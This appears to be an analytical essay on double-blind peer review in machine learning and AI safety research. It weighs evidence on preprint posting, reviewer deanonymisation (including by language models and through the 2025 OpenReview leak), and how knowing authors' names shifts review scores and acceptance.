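The journal is a poor fit for much of the work that is arguably most urgent. Papers there should make a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The journal declines benchmark papers, and tests of what models can or tend to do, unless they offer a theoretical or conceptual advance. It does welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most capable systems, so a paper like *Emergent Misalignment* might qualify if it drew a general lesson from its results.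 A quick report of one fault in one chatbot would not qualify, and its authors would have to choose between a conference and no formal review.

Authors who could submit to either the journal or a conference also have to choose, because the journal is archival, meaning that its version is the permanent one and they cannot publish the same work at a conference. A team rejected by ICLR in December could send its arXiv preprint to the journal without waiting for a deadline. Moving from the journal to a conference would be more awkward. The journal announces papers once they pass an initial check by the editors, so anyone can infer that a paper that was announced but never published was rejected or withdrawn. If the team then submitted it to ICML, a reviewer who came across the old announcement could learn who wrote the paper and that it had probably failed at the journal.

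## Whether early posting changes reviews, and who gains

Opponents of early posting believe that it lets reviewers learn who wrote a paper, that knowing this changes their scores, and that well-known authors benefit. Researchers have tested each of these beliefs. The fullest evidence since ACL dropped its ban comes from Pranav and colleagues, who looked for preprints of 46,923 papers, surveyed 75 researchers, interviewed 14 and analysed 1,923 reviews. Their work covers natural language processing, of which AI safety is a small part.

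### How many authors post early

Pranav and colleagues searched arXiv for papers published at ACL venues from 2019 to 2025. In 2023, the last full year of the ban, 19.9% of the papers had a preprint online before the submission deadline. The share rose to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. Reviewers could have found preprints of even more papers, because these figures exclude those posted after the deadline, during review.

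Pranav and colleagues also ranked institutions by how many papers they had published. In 2019 the top 50 institutions and those ranked below 250 posted early at almost the same rate, 7.5% and 7.9%. By 2025 the rates were 52.2% and 35.8%, with the middle tier at 44.1%. The researchers attribute the widening gap to the repeal. The timing supports this, since early posting nearly doubled in a year, but it had already more than doubled under the ban. Without a comparable set of conferences that kept a ban, nobody can tell how much the gap would have widened without the repeal.

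Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that 1,934 of the 5,361 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICML 2021, or 36%, were on arXiv before review ended. Authors from higher-ranked institutions were somewhat more likely to post early.

In the survey by Pranav and colleagues, 17% of respondents said they usually promoted a paper before submitting it, 56% waited for acceptance and 21% did not promote their papers at all. Early promotion was more common in a pooled group of research areas that included safety and alignment (22%) than in one that included machine translation and languages with little data (7%). This fits safety researchers' reputation for promoting work early but is very weak evidence for it, because only about 13 people in the whole survey promoted before submission and there is no separate figure for safety. Respondents could also name up to three areas,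 and the question counted seminars and workshops as promotion.

Location seemed to matter more. Seven of the 12 respondents from the countries that publish least did not promote their work, compared with about one in ten of those from the countries that publish most. A participant from North Africa gave fear of trolls and hostility as one reason.

### How reviewers find out

Rastogi and colleagues sent an anonymous one-question survey to reviewers at ICML 2021 and at EC 2021, a smaller conference on economics and computation. They asked whether reviewers had searched the internet for any paper assigned to them, and told them not to count accidental discoveries. At ICML, 36% of 753 respondents said they had searched, and at EC, 42% of 97 did. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers replied. Rastogi and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, because reviewers who had searched had a reason not to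 answer. Neither conference had a clear rule against searching at the time. ICML now bans it, which may have made searching less common there.

They also asked reviewers whether they had seen their assigned papers outside the review process, for example on social media or at a seminar. ICML's reviewers had seen 8.4% of the assigned papers that were on arXiv. Since only 36% of submissions were on arXiv, reviewers had come across about 3% of all assigned papers by chance. They probably learned who wrote at least as many papers by searching deliberately.

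The figure at EC was 20.5%, although reviewers there were asked about papers in their areas that they had not been assigned. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that EC's figure was higher because its community is smaller and more closely connected. AI safety is probably more like EC than ICML in this respect, since many of its specialists read the same forum.

In the survey by Pranav and colleagues, about 69% of those who had worked as reviewers had at least once found a paper's anonymity compromised by a preprint or social media. The paper also states that 90.7% of respondents had known the authors or institution of a paper under review, but this does not match its detailed results. Even the 69% figure covers a whole reviewing career, so it is weak evidence about the risk to any one paper. Only 14.5% of respondents had ever learned of praise on social media for a paper they were reviewing, so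 the effect that opponents of promotion worry about most appears to be fairly rare.

### Leaks and language models

Authors can lose their anonymity without posting anything, as they did in the OpenReview leak during ICLR 2026. ICLR learned of the fault on 27 November 2025. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but a file of submission details was already circulating, and by the next morning someone had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. The fault had begun three weeks before ICLR learned of it, at the start of the authors' reply period. Reviewers had written their original scores before any names leaked, so ICLR could return to those scores. For ACL's conferences, ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) described the effect on the review process as "very minor" because reviewers had finished nearly all their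 reviews.

ICLR publishes authors' names after its decisions anyway, so most authors lost about two months of anonymity. Reviewers lost theirs permanently.

Language models are a more lasting threat to anonymity. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models on 120 language-processing papers that appeared on arXiv between 19 and 22 October 2026. The models had no web access or list of candidates. When papers that a detector labelled as AI-written were excluded, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 43%. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 before any of the papers appeared, so it could not have memorised their author lists.

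Authors can do little to stop a model from identifying them. Opus 5.5 named an author for 61% of the papers that cited their authors' own work, and still did so for 30% of those that did not. In a smaller test on 34 papers, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only a title and abstract and asked it to name two people working on the problem. It named an author for 53% of the papers, compared with 76% when given the full text and 12% when given five keywords. Using another model to rewrite papers and disguise their style reduced Opus 5.5's success rate only from 34.7% to 31.4%.

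Even older models can help identify who wrote an anonymous paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave an open model a title, an abstract and five possible authors who worked on similar topics. It chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Twenty graduate researchers chose correctly only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so their results are a poor guide to what an experienced reviewer could do.

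Models identify some people much more easily than others. Desai and colleagues also tested Fable 5.2 on 15,136 private reviews from ICML 2020, and it named the reviewer of 55% of them. It succeeded with 76% of reviews by the people it rated most familiar and with none by people unfamiliar to it. If the same is true of papers, famous authors will lose their anonymity while beginners keep it, even if conferences ban early posting. However, reviewers have to decide to ask a model, and neither team measured how many do.

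### What a name does to a score

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a randomised experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. WSDM had always told reviewers who the authors were. For 2017 the organisers randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names, and gave each paper two reviewers from each group.

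Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from leading institutions. The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for a famous author, 1.58 times for a top university and 2.10 times for a top company. If a paper had a 25% chance of a positive review from someone who didn't know its origin, the chance from a reviewer who did would be about 35% for a famous author and 41% for a top company.

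Some of this difference may have arisen before anyone read the papers. Reviewers who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured top institutions when they bid, so the same paper may have had different kinds of reviewer in the two groups. The experiment also stopped before reviewers discussed the papers, and it does not show how many decisions would have changed. Early posting should have a smaller effect than WSDM's old policy, because a preprint reveals the authors only to reviewers who come across it.

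Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) studied preprints using about 5,050 submissions to ICLR 2019 and 2020. Among papers by the most-cited authors, ICLR accepted a larger share of those on arXiv before the reviews came out than of the others. Among papers by the least-cited authors, it accepted a smaller share of those posted early. Both differences also appeared among papers with borderline scores. Reviewers with less confidence in their expertise showed the pattern most clearly, which makes sense if they rely on authors' names when unsure.

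Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not claim that preprints caused any of this. Rastogi and colleagues pointed out that famous authors may simply post their better papers. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also appear to have chosen the direction of their statistical tests after looking at the charts, which makes a chance pattern more likely to pass as real.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of posting from the quality of the paper. They took 1,486 papers from ICLR's 2018 to 2022 submissions that were on arXiv before the reviewing deadline. They matched each with a similar paper that was not, using 18 characteristics, including topic, length, the authors' citations and their institutions' records at ICLR. The acceptance rate was about ten percentage points higher for the early papers. But the early papers also collected about twice as many citations over three years, which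 suggests that they were better or more interesting to begin with.

The researchers therefore used later citations as a stand-in for quality. In outline, they calculated:

effect of posting = (difference in acceptance rate) − (difference in the share of highly cited papers)

If papers posted early were ten percentage points more likely to be accepted and eight points more likely to be highly cited, the estimated effect would be two points. Elazar and colleagues calculated nine versions of this estimate, varying the definition of "highly cited" and counting citations over one to three years. The effect was below four points in seven versions and statistically indistinguishable from zero in four. The two versions they considered most reliable gave −2.6 and 2.2 points.

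The method assumes that posting early does not itself attract citations. The researchers counted citations from the day each paper first appeared, so papers posted early had no head start. But if posting first brings a paper more credit, as authors who worry about scooping believe, the calculation subtracts too much and underestimates the effect. The true effect could then be anywhere from roughly zero to ten points.

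### Whether famous institutions gain most

Pranav and colleagues concluded that early posting changes reviews. They studied 1,923 reviews from ACL venues between late 2023 and mid-2025, in which reviewers scored papers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores by the rank of the authors' institution.

| Institution rank | Early preprint | No early preprint | Gap | Authors known | Authors unknown | Gap |
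|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3.25 | 3.05 | 0.20 | 3.47 | 3.21 | 0.26 |
| 51–250 | 3.32 | 3.08 | 0.24 | 3.26 | 3.21 | 0.05 |
| Below 250 | 3.29 | 3.20 | 0.09 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 0.10 |

The result for known authors supports that conclusion. Top-tier papers scored 0.26 points higher when reviewers said they knew who wrote them, equivalent to about one reviewer in four adding a full point. This gap was statistically significant, while the gaps in the other tiers were much smaller and not significant. A direct comparison also found a significant difference between tiers.

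The result for preprints supports it much less strongly. Middle-tier papers had a larger gap than top-tier papers, 0.24 points against 0.20. The middle-tier gap was not statistically significant, but that may be because there were fewer reviews, and it does not show that those authors gained less. Pranav and colleagues reported that the top tier gained 0.15 points more than lower tiers. This does not match the averages, in which the top tier's gap is 0.04 points smaller than the middle tier's and 0.11 larger than the lowest tier's. The paper also describes the top tier as the baseline of its statistical model, in which case the model should show how the other tiers differ from the top tier, and not give a separate figure for it.

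Earlier evidence is just as mixed. Elazar and colleagues found that, before adjusting for quality, early posting was associated with a 2.4-point gain in acceptance for the top ten institutions and a gain of about 12 points for everyone else. The margins of error overlap, so these results do not prove that less famous institutions gain more, but they also do not justify the researchers' conclusion that the effect is the same for every group. Tomkins and colleagues describe an older randomised experiment by Rebecca Blank at an economics journal, in which authors from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew their names, while those at the top and bottom saw no significant difference. A name may help most when it reassures a reviewer who would otherwise have doubts.

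Pranav and colleagues' review data covered only accepted papers. They treated this as a control for quality, arguing that every paper had met the same standard. But accepted papers still range from borderline to outstanding, and leading laboratories may post their best work early. Reviewers who know the authors may also work in the same specialty and like its papers more.

Leaving out rejected papers also hides what matters most, which is how often an author's fame changes a decision. If a famous name gets a weak paper accepted, the paper's modest score lowers the average for known authors, while an unknown author's equally weak paper is rejected and left out of the data. The real advantage of being known could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

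Pranav and colleagues' figures give little support to their argument that reviewers who know the authors write worse reviews. For top-tier papers, reviewers who knew the authors wrote more (430 words versus 368) and made fewer vague complaints, and automatic helpfulness ratings barely differed. Reviews of top-tier papers were shorter and somewhat less helpful when the paper had an early preprint, but that comparison is by preprint status, not by whether reviewers knew the authors.

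### Whether ACL's ban protected anyone

Pranav and colleagues found no evidence that the ban had protected underrepresented researchers, and most of their interviewees were indifferent to its repeal or favoured it. But they did not run the natural test, which would have been to compare scores before and after the repeal. They relied mainly on what participants remembered and believed in late 2025, and they recruited partly through groups for underrepresented researchers, whose members made up 59% of survey respondents. Some participants defended anonymity strongly, and one called it "what protects underrepresented people".

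Their other results suggest that the ban did some good. If reviewers favour top-tier authors they recognise, a rule that keeps most preprints offline should reduce that advantage. Pranav and colleagues concede that anonymity reduced some of the benefits that well-resourced researchers get from preprints and promotion.

A rough calculation suggests that the benefit was small. If preprints caused all of the score gaps in the table, then at 2025 posting rates they would raise the average top-tier score by 0.10 points and the average lowest-tier score by 0.03, giving the top tier an advantage of 0.07 points on a five-point scale. If both tiers had posted at the overall 2023 rate, the advantage would have been 0.02. The difference of 0.05 points would change the outcome for a few borderline papers, and most authors would never notice it. This fits the survey, in which 76% agreed that preprints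 favour well-resourced institutions but only 20% thought that preprinting affected the acceptance of their own papers.

Including the month before the deadline in ACL's ban seems to have added little protection. At ICML 2021, Rastogi and colleagues found that reviewers had seen 8.1% of the papers posted in the month before the deadline and 8.6% of those posted earlier. A group that finished early enough to post before ACL's ban began would have been about as visible as one that posted the day before the deadline. At EC, reviewers had seen 23.8% of the papers posted in the last month and 18.1% of those posted earlier, but only 74 papers were posted in that month.

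Elazar and colleagues called for a randomised trial, in which some authors would agree to post before review and others to stay anonymous until the decision. The trial would need many volunteers willing to let chance decide when they could publicise their work. ACL removed its ban on the day Elazar and colleagues learned that a conference had accepted their paper.
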